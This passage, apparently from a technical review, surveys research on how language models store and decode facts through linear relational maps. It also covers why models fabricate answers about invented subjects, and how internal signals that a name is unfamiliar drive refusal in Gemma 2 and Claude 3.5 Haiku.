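| Relation | Subjects per object | Faithfulness of the map | Median rank of the answer in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport of an athlete | 64 | 0.95 | 17 |
| Continent of a landmark | 189 | 0.92 | 270 |
| Instrument of a musician | 86 | 0.89 | 52 |
| Capital of a country | 1.0 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Position of an athlete | 68 | 0.61 | 4,400 |
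| Headquarters of a company | 4.1 | 0.54 | 17,000 |
| Currency of a country | 1.3 | 0.40 | 31,000 |
| Father of a person | 1.0 | 0.07 | 5,100 |
| CEO of a company | 1.0 | 0.05 | 32,000 |

Across 28 relations, the lens score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Leaving out any one type of subject, such as people or countries, gives a correlation between 0.70 and 0.80. The correlation also stays about the same after controlling for how likely the model is to produce each answer in general text, so common answer tokens don't explain it.

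The result depends on details of the setup. Two relations have years as answers, and their maps at first seemed perfectly faithful because both the map and the model produced a space before the year. Without a correction for this, the overall correlation would have been 0.42. In six other models, the correlation ranges from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, adding a line break before the prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66. In Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, decoding the subject state directly with the older logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens did. So there is more support for the idea that the subject state predicts linearity than for using the entity lens to read that state.

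The choice of reference subjects also matters. For 61 French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the reference people spoke other languages, but 665 when they were all French speakers too, because the subtraction removed the answer. A version of the lens without the subtraction avoids this problem and predicts faithfulness about as well.

### The number of possible answers

The lens score predicts faithfulness very poorly for some relations. For a person's father, the line that Rohweder and colleagues fitted through all the relations predicts a faithfulness of about 45 percent, but the actual figure is 7 percent. Mothers and CEOs also fall well below the line. An athlete's position has nearly the same lens score as a person's father, but its linear map is 61 percent faithful.

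When a relation has only a few possible answers, a rough linear map can pick the right one even if the subject state contains only weak information about it. An average of 68 athletes in the dataset share each sports position, but almost every father is the answer for just one person, so the map has to choose among hundreds of names and a small error leads to the wrong one. The number of possible answers also explains why some relations do better than the lens predicts. People aren't usually "known for" the gender of their first name, but the map only has to choose between two answers.

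The number of subjects per object on its own correlates only weakly with faithfulness (0.36). But it does predict how far a relation lies above or below the line (0.60), so it adds information that the lens doesn't provide. A relation can still fit a linear map when each subject has a different answer, as with countries and their capitals. There are far fewer capitals than fathers, and capitals rank much higher in the lens.

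### Which part of the map belongs to the relation

Rohweder and colleagues also swapped the two parts of a map, the subject term βWs and the offset b, between relations to see what each contributes. They used the 22 countries from the earlier test because each country's capital isn't its largest city, so a correct answer for one relation would be wrong for the other.

The unmodified capital map named 12 of the capitals correctly. A map with the same offset but the matrix W from the largest-city relation also named 12. Using the capital matrix with the largest-city offset reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The offset alone never gave a correct answer, so the information about the country must have come from the matrix term. The offset apparently determines whether the answer is a capital or a largest city.

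When the matrix came from a less similar relation, the country's currency, the number of correct capitals fell to 6. So a matrix isn't fully general, but closely related relations can share much of it. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Its maps extract broad properties that recur across relations. For example, the country of a capital city and the country of a food both involve a general "country of" property. The maps also contain so much overlapping information that the researchers could compress a whole collection of them with little loss of accuracy. If this is right, a relation has a good linear map when it involves one of the broad properties the model already extracts, and a map fitted on one relation works for another only when their meanings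 are close.

### A theory of attributes stored together

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why a subject state would contain linearly readable attributes. It considers a single-layer transformer that must memorise facts about N subjects and R relations. The transformer could store every fact in its weights as a lookup table, which would have to grow in proportion to the number of facts, or it could store the facts in the subjects' vectors.

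Suppose the model has to remember Gould's instrument and birthplace. In their construction, Gould's vector contains one block of numbers for "piano" and another for "Toronto". A small MLP then selects a block according to the relation. Its units output zero for any negative input, so the relation can switch off an unwanted block by pushing its inputs below zero. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that vectors of the following size are enough:

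d = 6R log N + 1

The logarithm makes this efficient, because doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

They then trained small models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training finds this solution. When the models could adjust the subject vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise up to 16 relations. A separate linear map for each relation then recovered the right attribute with nearly perfect accuracy from the vectors of subjects it wasn't fitted on. When the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values, the models needed 512 dimensions to memorise 16 relations, but they still learned every fact. Linear maps from these fixed vectors did no better than chance. These models stored the facts without a linear map from the subject, as GPT-J may do for facts about CEOs.

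The experiment also weakens the explanation that Hernandez and colleagues suggested. Each relation had 4,096 different answers, one for each subject, and the linear maps still worked, so a large set of answers doesn't rule out a linear encoding. It may make one harder to find with only eight examples, though. These models also saw every fact equally often, while real text mentions some CEOs far more often than others.

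To check that the facts were in the subject vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the rest of the trained model and replaced those vectors with ones that encoded a different set of random facts. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so its MLP had learned a general way to select attributes rather than storing particular answers.

They also tested models whose vectors were too small for all the facts. In models with 24 to 48 dimensions and 16 relations, 78 to 84 percent of errors were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, as if the model answered "Toronto" when asked for Gould's instrument, so the models weren't guessing at random. At 48 dimensions, the models split the probability almost evenly between the correct attribute and the subject's other attributes, which is a visible sign of uncertainty. Nobody has shown that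 fabrications in large models arise this way.

For pretrained models, the only evidence comes from probes. Ravfogel and colleagues tested five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the subject state, then tested it on other subjects. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The best layers were usually 50 to 80 percent of the way through the model, which fits the idea that earlier layers add attributes to the subject state.

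They repeated the test with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only those the model could recall. In three models, the right token came first for 53 to 55 percent of facts, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the most common answer. Linear information about attributes is therefore widespread. But the averages combine several relations for each type of subject, so we can't tell from them whether better probes would also work for CEOs. The results also don't show that the models use this information, because the researchers ran their causal tests only on the small synthetic models.

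### Variation between models, wordings and subjects

How linear a relation looks also depends on the model and the wording. Valer and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-2B on four properties of sentences. They trained a probe to predict, from the sentence alone, how the model would answer questions about it. For the language of a sentence, the probe's predictions scored 0.98 out of 1 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. Gemma was also much worse at identifying the language. In Llama, language and tense were already easy to read in the early layers, while whether a sentence is true was easiest to read in the middle layers.

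The wording of the question affected Llama, the larger model, less than Gemma. When the question was whether a sentence was true, the probes for Llama did about equally well with "Yes/No", "True/False" or "Valid/Invalid" as the possible answers, but Gemma's results varied substantially, especially in its early layers. Asking in Italian or Spanish instead of English what language a sentence was in lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 points. These properties have at most 20 possible answers and can be identified from the text, so the results may not carry over to facts about people or companies.

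Two models can differ in their hidden states even if they give every possible next word the same probability. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, asked whether a relation could be linear in one such model and nonlinear in the other. Let f(s) be the final hidden state for a text s that mentions the subject, and f(sq) the final state after adding the question q. The relation is linear if, for every s:

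f(sq) = Af(s) + a

Now make a second model by multiplying every final state by an invertible matrix M, with a matching change to the output vectors so that all the probabilities stay the same. Its states are f′ = Mf, and therefore:

f′(sq) = M(Af(s) + a) = (MAM⁻¹)f′(s) + Ma

The matrix and offset are different, but the relation is still linear. Marconato and colleagues prove a more general version that also covers models with hidden states of different sizes. Two such models need to match only in the parts of their states that affect the output. If a relation's linearity lies within those parts, it holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

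Linearity of this kind therefore follows from the probabilities that a model has learned from its training data, not from how that particular model happens to arrange its numbers. But the theorem applies to final states, while the maps for factual relations start from a middle layer. Real models also never learn exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem doesn't predict that Llama and Gemma should agree.

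The fit varies within a relation too. McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, found that linear maps generalise better to facts that the model retrieves accurately, and better between subjects with similar meanings. A map that fits one group of subjects may therefore fit another poorly.

Some relations combine several smaller ones. An athlete's position means different things in baseball and football, and the product-maker relation of Lu and colleagues covers both cars and software. Rohweder and colleagues computed the offset for the position relation 500 times, each time from a different random group of eight athletes. The resulting maps tended to give fewer correct positions when the group contained more footballers. The effect was small, since the number of correct answers ranged only from 17 to 20 out of 24 across the 500 groups.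 It could be larger for a relation whose subjects have less in common.

### Relation, subject or training data

Whether a linear map fits depends on both the relation and the subject. The same map for capitals works better for well-known countries than for rarer ones. The relation matters too. When Rohweder and colleagues tried to include currencies in their swapping experiment, the currency map gave the right answer for only 1 of 10 countries, although the same kind of map worked for more than half of the capitals. A model can therefore have a detailed representation of a country and still make its currency harder to read than its capital.

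The best explanation is that linearity depends on how strongly a subject's state encodes the attribute and how precise a map must be to pick out the answer. The required precision depends on how many answers the relation allows and how much its subjects have in common. Training data probably affects how strongly the attribute is encoded, by determining which attributes a model learns to associate with a subject. The role of training data is the least certain part of this explanation, because studies of real training data are correlational and their results differ on which frequency matters most.

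A relation's average is weak evidence about any single fact. When Rohweder and colleagues compared the lens with the map subject by subject, the median correlation within a relation was only 0.24. One reason is that the subject state may represent the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the lens was the start of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing services. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens showed "machining", since CNC also stands for a way of controlling machine tools. In such cases, the model can start from the wrong subject even when the relation is highly linear.

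## How models answer questions about invented subjects

A wrong answer about a real but obscure person is hard to interpret, because the model may have confused the person with something else, as with Rolf Thommessen. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about invented subjects, such as Busu Bobaka, for which the right answer is always a refusal. The models they tested often named an instrument for an invented musician but were much less likely to name a CEO for an invented company.

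The proposed explanation is that the relation between musicians and their instruments is linear, while the relation between companies and their CEOs isn't. If one linear map gives the right instrument for almost every musician, a model can also apply it to a name it has never seen and get a plausible answer. No such map exists for CEOs, so the model has to retrieve each fact separately, and when it has nothing to retrieve, no answer competes with a refusal.

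In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Lu and colleagues also claimed that a model has no separate record of a fact that follows from a general rule, which makes it harder for the model to detect that the fact is missing. The abstract of the final version, which they will present at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, claims only that linear relations easily produce plausible answers and nonlinear ones don't.

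### How a shared map could supply a default answer

The toy model from earlier illustrates the hypothesis, though it is not evidence that real models work this way. Its map doubles the subject state and adds the offset (0.3, 0.1). The answer vectors are piano (1, 0), trumpet (0, 1) and guitar (−1, 0). Suppose an invented musician has the subject state (0.05, 0.05), which is weak and favours neither the piano nor the trumpet. The map gives:

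2 × (0.05, 0.05) + (0.3, 0.1) = (0.4, 0.2)

The scores are 0.4 for piano, 0.2 for trumpet and −0.4 for guitar, so the state decodes to piano. The subject adds the same amount to the piano and trumpet scores, so piano scores higher than trumpet only because of the offset. Any weaker state also decodes to piano, whatever its direction.

The top answer for Glenn Gould is also piano, but with a score of 2.1, against 0.3 for trumpet. Converting the scores to probabilities in the usual way gives piano 85 percent for Gould and 44 percent for the invented musician. A model that always outputs the top answer will output piano for both, despite this difference.

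If refusal is added as a fourth option with a fixed score of 1, the invented musician gets a refusal, while Gould still gets the piano and Miles Davis, whose score for trumpet is 1.9, still gets the trumpet. The obscure trumpeter from the earlier example also gets a refusal, because his score for trumpet is only 0.6, even though the map has the right answer. If the fixed score for refusal is 0.2 instead, all four get an instrument. A shared map therefore supplies a candidate answer, but the model can still refuse if it favours refusing strongly enough.

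An invented name probably doesn't produce a subject state near zero in a real model, since its parts have associations of their own. But a similar argument applies to a subject that looks like an average one. Rohweder and colleagues write the map in a form that makes this easy to see:

LRE(s) = mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

Here the sᵢ are the subjects used to build the map, F(sᵢ) is the model's output state for each, and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at that subject. If s is close to the average of the sᵢ and the Jacobians are similar, the second term nearly cancels. This leaves the average output state for known musicians, which could well decode to a common instrument. Rohweder and colleagues note that without the scale factor β, this constant part dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

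They also decoded the offset alone in OLMo-3-7B. For 24 athletes, it produced the right sport 6 times and the right position 7 times, presumably because it decodes to the same common answer for nearly everyone. When they recomputed the position offset from 500 different groups of athletes, it got exactly 7 right every time. For these two relations, the offset behaves much like a default answer. It produced none of the 22 capitals correctly, but a constant answer could be right for at most one, so this doesn't show whether the offset decodes to a plausible capital.

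Research on neural networks in general also gives a reason to expect default answers. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often converge to a constant. This constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. It is unclear whether invented names are unusual enough for this to apply, because many consist of ordinary parts.

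Parts of an invented name can also suggest an answer. Qwen2.5-7B placed the invented BlueRidge Group in Roanoke, Virginia, a city next to the Blue Ridge Mountains. This looks more like a guess based on the name than a default answer the model would give for any company. Such guesses can be as fluent and unfounded as default answers, so a high fabrication rate doesn't by itself show that a model is using defaults.

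### The SyntHal experiment

Lu and colleagues call their set of invented subjects SyntHal. The final version has 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, including a musician's instrument, an athlete's sport, a person's father, a company's CEO, a star's constellation and a superhero's archenemy. The researchers made the names by combining parts from fixed lists. They had asked ChatGPT to write these lists and to avoid celebrities and well-known companies. Some of the resulting names, such as Emily Brown, surely belong to real people, but a question that gives only the name doesn't identify any of them.

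The main experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model was instructed to answer with a single short phrase and output its most likely token at each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every answer as a refusal or a fabrication. In the first version of the study, its labels matched human labels on all 200 randomly sampled answers.

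The researchers measured each relation's linearity on real subjects using delta-cos, which is how much closer a fitted map brings a subject's state to that of the correct object. They then tested whether relations with a higher delta-cos also had more fabrication about invented subjects. They computed the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 15 relations.

| Model | Mean fabrication rate | Correlation with linearity | 95% interval |
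|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.658 | 0.185 to 0.945 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.583 | 0.404 to 0.795 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.836 | 0.666 to 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.599 | 0.335 to 0.837 |

The correlation is positive in all four models. Squaring it shows that linearity accounts for about a third of the variation between relations in Llama and about 70 percent in Mistral. But each correlation is based on only 15 points, so the intervals are wide. For Gemma, the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect.

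The first version had only six relations but 1,000 invented subjects for each, and its results differed widely between relations. It measured linearity with a translation instead of a full linear map. The delta-cos values below are averages over the four models.

| Question | Delta-cos | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport of an athlete | 0.74 | 99% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
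| Instrument of a musician | 0.74 | 100% | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| Official language of a country | 0.67 | 33% | 12% | 37% | 51% |
| Headquarters of a company | 0.63 | 92% | 46% | 98% | 98% |
| Father's first name | 0.48 | 0% | 12% | 6% | 44% |
| CEO of a company | 0.48 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 28% |

Gemma named an instrument for every invented musician but never named a father. Qwen gave a first name for 44 percent of the fathers, so a model can fabricate an answer without a good linear map for the relation. This counts against the claim that nonlinear relations leave no answer to compete with a refusal, because a model can always guess a common first name.

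Official languages don't fit the pattern well. The relation is slightly more linear than headquarters, yet every model fabricated far fewer answers about it. The delta-cos for languages comes from only six test pairs, so it may be inaccurate. Invented countries may also be easy to detect, because there are only about 200 real ones and most appear often in text. An unfamiliar musician is much less surprising. The final set of 15 relations includes none with countries as subjects.

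Lu and colleagues also tested models with 24 and 123 billion parameters. A 24-billion-parameter model answered that Busu Bobaka, an invented person, is a YouTuber, so fabrication about invented people isn't confined to the smallest models. Two more models are too few to establish how the link between fabrication and linearity changes with size.

### Checks on the correlation

The correlation doesn't depend on any single relation. When the researchers left out one relation at a time, it stayed between 0.52 and 0.88 across the four models. It also stayed positive when they replaced the full linear map with a translation (0.57 to 0.81) and when they measured linearity by faithfulness instead of delta-cos (0.53 to 0.83).

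The invented names could have caused the pattern if, for example, the musicians' names sounded more real than the companies'. To test this, the researchers had Gemini rate all 3,000 names for how much each looked like a real entity, a made-up word or something from fiction. The correlation in the combined data from all four models was still 0.67 to 0.70 after controlling for any one of these ratings. Controlling for the length of the names and questions gave similar results. However, these checks don't measure whether the tested model itself treats a name as familiar.

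Privacy may explain part of the pattern, since refusals on privacy grounds also count as refusals. A model that has learned not to discuss people's families would have low fabrication rates for fathers and mothers, two relations that are also nonlinear. Leaving out one relation at a time doesn't rule this out, because leaving out fathers still keeps mothers in the analysis. Privacy can't explain the whole pattern, though, since it doesn't apply to company CEOs, whose names are usually public.

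### Wrong answers about real subjects

The hypothesis also predicts that when a model gets a wrong answer about a real subject from a shared map, the answer should still be of the right type, since the map takes every musician's state towards instruments. Lu and colleagues found that 80.9 percent of wrong answers about real subjects were of the right type. For example, when a model got someone's profession wrong, it usually still named a profession. In one exception, a model asked about an athlete's position replied with the title of a vice president at the publisher Condé Nast.

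The more linear a relation was, the more often wrong answers were of the right type, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82 across 15 relations. A second rating measured only whether the answer named something that publicly exists, regardless of the subject. "Salomon Menuhin", the father that one model invented for Yehudi Menuhin, would not qualify. This rating's correlation with linearity was also above 0.7 in every model.

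These results fit the hypothesis, but they would be likely even if the hypothesis were false. Because the number of instruments is limited, a model that understands the question will almost certainly name a real one. A made-up answer about someone's father can easily combine a common first name with the subject's surname and refer to nobody.

The models' answers about real subjects were also more often right when the relation was more linear. This held in all four models across 28 relations. The researchers left refusals out of the accuracy figures because they couldn't tell whether a refusal about a real subject was right.

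In the first version, Lu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to models learning a rare fact more easily when it fits a general pattern than when they have to memorise it separately. Default answers may also contribute, since a guess of "piano" is right for Edmund Neupert but counts as a fabrication for Busu Bobaka.

The higher accuracy suggests another explanation for the main result. During training, a model may have learned to answer the kinds of questions it usually gets right and refuse the kinds it usually gets wrong. It would then answer questions about instruments more readily than questions about CEOs, even when the subjects were invented. Linearity would predict fabrication because it predicts accuracy, even if the map didn't produce the fabricated answer.

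### Linearity or the number of possible answers

The number of possible answers may be the most serious confounder. A relation with few possible answers is easier to fit with a linear map, but models may also be less likely to refuse questions about it for a reason unrelated to linear maps.

Suppose a model always outputs its most likely option, and for two questions about an invented person it assigns 30 percent of the probability to a refusal and 70 percent to specific answers. If asked which instrument the person plays, it might split the 70 percent into 40 for piano and 30 for guitar, so it answers piano. If asked for the father's first name, it might spread the 70 percent evenly over 100 names, giving each 0.7 percent, so it refuses. It fabricates only the instrument, although the probability of refusal is the same for both questions. This example is simplified, because real models choose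 one token at a time and don't spread their guesses evenly.

Lu and colleagues tested this by computing the effective number of answers for each relation from the correct answers in the dataset:

N = exp(H), where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of subjects that have a given answer. N is 4 when four answers are equally common, but falls to about 2.6 when one of them accounts for 70 percent of the subjects and the others for 10 percent each. N depends on both the number of answers and how much the common ones dominate.

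They then combined the data from the four models into 60 data points and tried to predict the fabrication rate. Differences between the models, together with the logarithm of N, explained 61.4 percent of the variation after adjusting for the number of predictors. Adding delta-cos raised this only to 64.6 percent, and its contribution was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088). With five other controls for the set of answers, such as the share of the most common answer, delta-cos remained significant.

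Linearity may still matter. With N controlled, an increase of 0.1 in delta-cos went with about 14 percentage points more fabrication, compared with 15 points when the control was the share of the most common answer. The estimate barely changed but became much less certain, as happens when two predictors vary together, so the data can't separate the effects of delta-cos and N well.

The p-values in this analysis may also be too low. The 60 points come from only 15 relations, and each relation has the same N in all four models, so the points aren't independent. Lu and colleagues allowed for this when they controlled for the ratings of the names, but the standard errors they report for the answer counts don't group the points by relation.

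Testing country capitals would help distinguish the two explanations, because a linear map fits this relation well even though each country has a different answer. Models should readily name capitals for invented countries if the shared map causes fabrication, and do so less often if the number of possible answers matters more. The result would be easier to interpret if the invented countries weren't obviously fake.

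All of this evidence is correlational. Lu and colleagues write that their result is "not direct evidence for the hypothesized causal mechanism", although they consider it suggestive. The experiment does not show that a model applied a linear map to an invented name, or that it would have refused if the map had been unavailable.

### The effect of the instructions

A model told to answer with a single short phrase has little room to explain that a person is unknown, so Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment without a system prompt, and then with one that told the model to answer only if it knew the answer and otherwise to say "I don't know". The table shows the mean fabrication rate under each condition.

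| Model | Short phrase | No system prompt | "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Without the system prompt, fabrication still correlated with linearity in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, at between 0.66 and 0.80. Llama fabricated too rarely to measure a meaningful correlation. The short-phrase instruction therefore doesn't explain the correlation in the other three models, though it strongly affects how often they fabricate.

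Qwen's fabrication rate fell from 87 percent to zero when the instructions allowed it to answer "I don't know". The relations were just as linear as before, so a shared linear map isn't enough to cause fabrication. This also weakens the original claim that linear relations make missing knowledge hard to detect, because permission to refuse probably wouldn't have helped so much if Qwen had no usable sign that it lacked the fact.

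A low fabrication rate may only mean that the prompt makes the model refuse more often, whatever the question. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a fabrication rate of zero. To rule this out, one would have to ask what instrument Glenn Gould played, using the same prompt, and check that the model still answers "piano".

### Invented terms and events

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 invented concepts. Most are technical terms or events, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", rather than people. They searched for each name in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded any that appeared. They didn't measure linearity, so their results don't directly test the hypothesis, but they show how much fabrication depends on the setting.

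Three of the models tested on PhantomBench also appear in the main SyntHal experiment. Under the short-phrase instruction, Qwen2.5-7B fabricated 87.1 percent of the time on SyntHal, more than any of the other three models, but only 9.1 percent on the full PhantomBench. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated 7.3 percent of the time there and Mistral-7B 33.9 percent. These results show that a model's fabrication rate isn't fixed, but the subjects, questions and instructions all differ between the two studies, so it's unclear which of them matters most.

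Larger models didn't consistently fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication generally fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. When asked where an invented event or other named entity was located, the 14-billion-parameter model fabricated an answer 16 percent of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 43 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger commercial model from 2025, fabricated one 36 percent of the time.

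Fabrication also depended on which attribute the question asked about, but the number of possible answers did not consistently predict it. For invented terms, models fabricated more when asked about a term's origin, uses or related concepts than when asked for a date or place. Jung and Gonen suggest this is because the more open questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. On SyntHal, by contrast, fabrication was more common for relations with fewer possible answers. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can build a plausible explanation of "entermolecule chemistry" from the parts of the term but can infer little about an invented person's father from the person's name.

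Results on invented concepts probably apply in part to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of concept, refusal rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare real concepts and at 0.32 with those for common ones. But the models that refused most often for invented concepts also tended to refuse more often for common real ones, so their low fabrication rates may come partly from a general tendency to refuse. The same concern applies to the "I don't know" prompt.

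A refusal can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 refusals and found that 11 (17 percent) contained false claims about related concepts. Both studies sort answers into refusals and fabrications, so neither would count these false claims.

Models were much better at rejecting an invented concept when asked directly whether it existed. At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B rejected or expressed doubt about invented events and other named entities 95 percent of the time when asked whether they existed. When asked for a place, it gave an answer 80 percent of the time. Like the questions about place, every question in SyntHal presupposes that its subject exists, such as which instrument Busu Bobaka played. A model may therefore be able to tell that a name is unfamiliar and still fabricate an answer when it isn't asked whether the subject exists.

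## How recognising the subject suppresses refusal

To refuse a question about Busu Bobaka, a model needs an internal sign that the name is unfamiliar, and that sign has to affect the output even though the question doesn't ask whether he exists. Ferrando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found such a sign in Gemma 2 and showed that changing it changes how often the model refuses. Anthropic researchers then described a circuit in one of their models in which refusal is the default and a familiar name suppresses it. Both mechanisms respond to whether the model recognises the subject, which it can do without knowing the requested fact.

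### Latents for known and unknown subjects

A hidden state mixes many properties, so its individual coordinates are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a learned direction, each a is its activation, and b is a constant vector. Researchers call each direction, together with its activation, a latent. For any input, most activations are zero. Increasing a latent's activation by α adds αd to the hidden state, which is a form of steering. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

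Researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They used its answers to sort the subjects into known and unknown, so the labels depend on what the model can recall rather than how often a name appears in text. The researchers acknowledge that some labels are wrong, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or know other facts about a subject than the ones they asked for.

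For each latent, they then measured how often it was active at the last token of the subject's name:

separation score = share of unknown subjects with the latent active − share of known subjects with it active

A latent active for 90 percent of unknown subjects and 10 percent of known ones would score 0.8. They reversed the subtraction to find latents for known subjects.

A latent with a high score might detect only obscure basketball players, so the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of subject and chose the top one. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The most general latents were also in the middle layers, in both this model and Llama 3.1 8B. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the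 early layers combine the parts of a name and add facts about the subject.

These latents respond to small changes in a name. The latent for known subjects is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the one for unknown subjects on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues also tested them on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown latent was active for 53 percent of the songs in the smaller Gemma model, 55 percent in the larger one and 76 percent in Llama, while the known latent was active for 6, 22 and 13 percent respectively. So the latents separate new songs from familiar ones, but in both Gemma models the unknown latent misses nearly half of the new ones.

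Unfamiliar names also tend to be improbable sequences of tokens, so the latents might only measure how predictable the text is. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability of the token was below 0.07 in all three models. This is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Most of the latents are active on less than 1 percent of tokens, which would keep the correlation low across all text even if predictability mattered for names. The tokens that activate the unknown latents also tend to be somewhat less probable than average.

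### Raising and removing the latents

To test whether the latents affect refusal, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to refuse some questions it can't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown subjects and counted the answers that contained standard refusal phrases. They steered the last token of the subject's name and the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction.

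Raising the unknown latent made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost 100 percent of the time for all four types of subject. Raising the known latent reduced refusals only slightly. The control was to raise ten random latents in the same layer by the same amount.

They also removed the unknown direction from the model. If d has length 1 and the rows of W are the vectors that a weight matrix can add to the hidden state, the edit is:

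W′ = W − W dᵀd

The researchers took every matrix that writes to the hidden state and subtracted the part of each row that points along the direction d. The model then refused far less often, which suggests that its ordinary refusals depend at least partly on d.

The steering results are less regular than they appear from the totals. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With the unknown latent raised by 200, it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500 it stopped refusing and called him a professional soccer player, and at 600 it refused again. The refusal at 200 was appropriate, but the reason the model gave was false, since a birthplace isn't real-time information.

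The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the known latent didn't reduce refusals. These experiments therefore provide better evidence that a sign of unfamiliarity can cause refusal than that a sign of familiarity can prevent it.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a subject. The smaller Gemma model favoured "Yes" even for unknown subjects. Raising the unknown latent for a known subject weakened this preference, and raising the known latent for an unknown subject strengthened it a little. The model's answers therefore depend partly on the same latents, but are unreliable.

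### The effect on recall

The latents also affect how the model retrieves an answer. In the smaller Gemma model, one attention head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 extract attributes from the subject. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". At the last position in the prompt, they attend more to the subject's name when the subject is known.

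Raising the unknown latent at the subject's name made the heads attend less to that name, even for a known subject. Raising the known latent had the opposite effect. Attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key computed from the state at an earlier one, so changing the subject's state can change its key and how much the heads attend to it. An unfamiliar name may therefore lead the model to extract less information as well as make refusal more likely.

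Ferrando and colleagues compared the average change in attention caused by the known and unknown latents with that caused by ten random latents. The known latent increased attention significantly more than all ten random latents in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of them in the smaller Gemma model and all ten in Llama, but only one in the larger Gemma model. The larger model's second-best unknown latent reduced attention more than nine of the ten, so the mechanism is probably present there too, but it doesn't depend on the latent that best detects unknown subjects.

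This role in recall may explain why the latents work in the chat model. The autoencoders were built from the base model, before any training to refuse. A base model can use information about whether a name is familiar to adjust how much it extracts from the name when predicting the next word. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training connected this existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. They show that the direction still works after chat training, but not how the training made the connection.

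### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLPs with a network of 30 million features, which are similar to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. This let them trace which features raised or lowered the activation of others on a single prompt. Because the traces describe the replacement network, the researchers tested their conclusions by changing the same features in the original model.

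One example is Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't recognise. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered pickleball. When a user asked for a one-word answer to which sport he plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Features related to sport still pushed towards naming one, much as a shared linear map might supply a default answer, but a second group of features pushed towards an apology and outweighed them.

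Lindsey and colleagues call the most important members of this second group "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any user-assistant conversation activate them directly, so the model tends to refuse by default. Features for unfamiliar names also promote refusal. A generic feature for first names helps activate these unfamiliar-name features, which suggests that the model treats names as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

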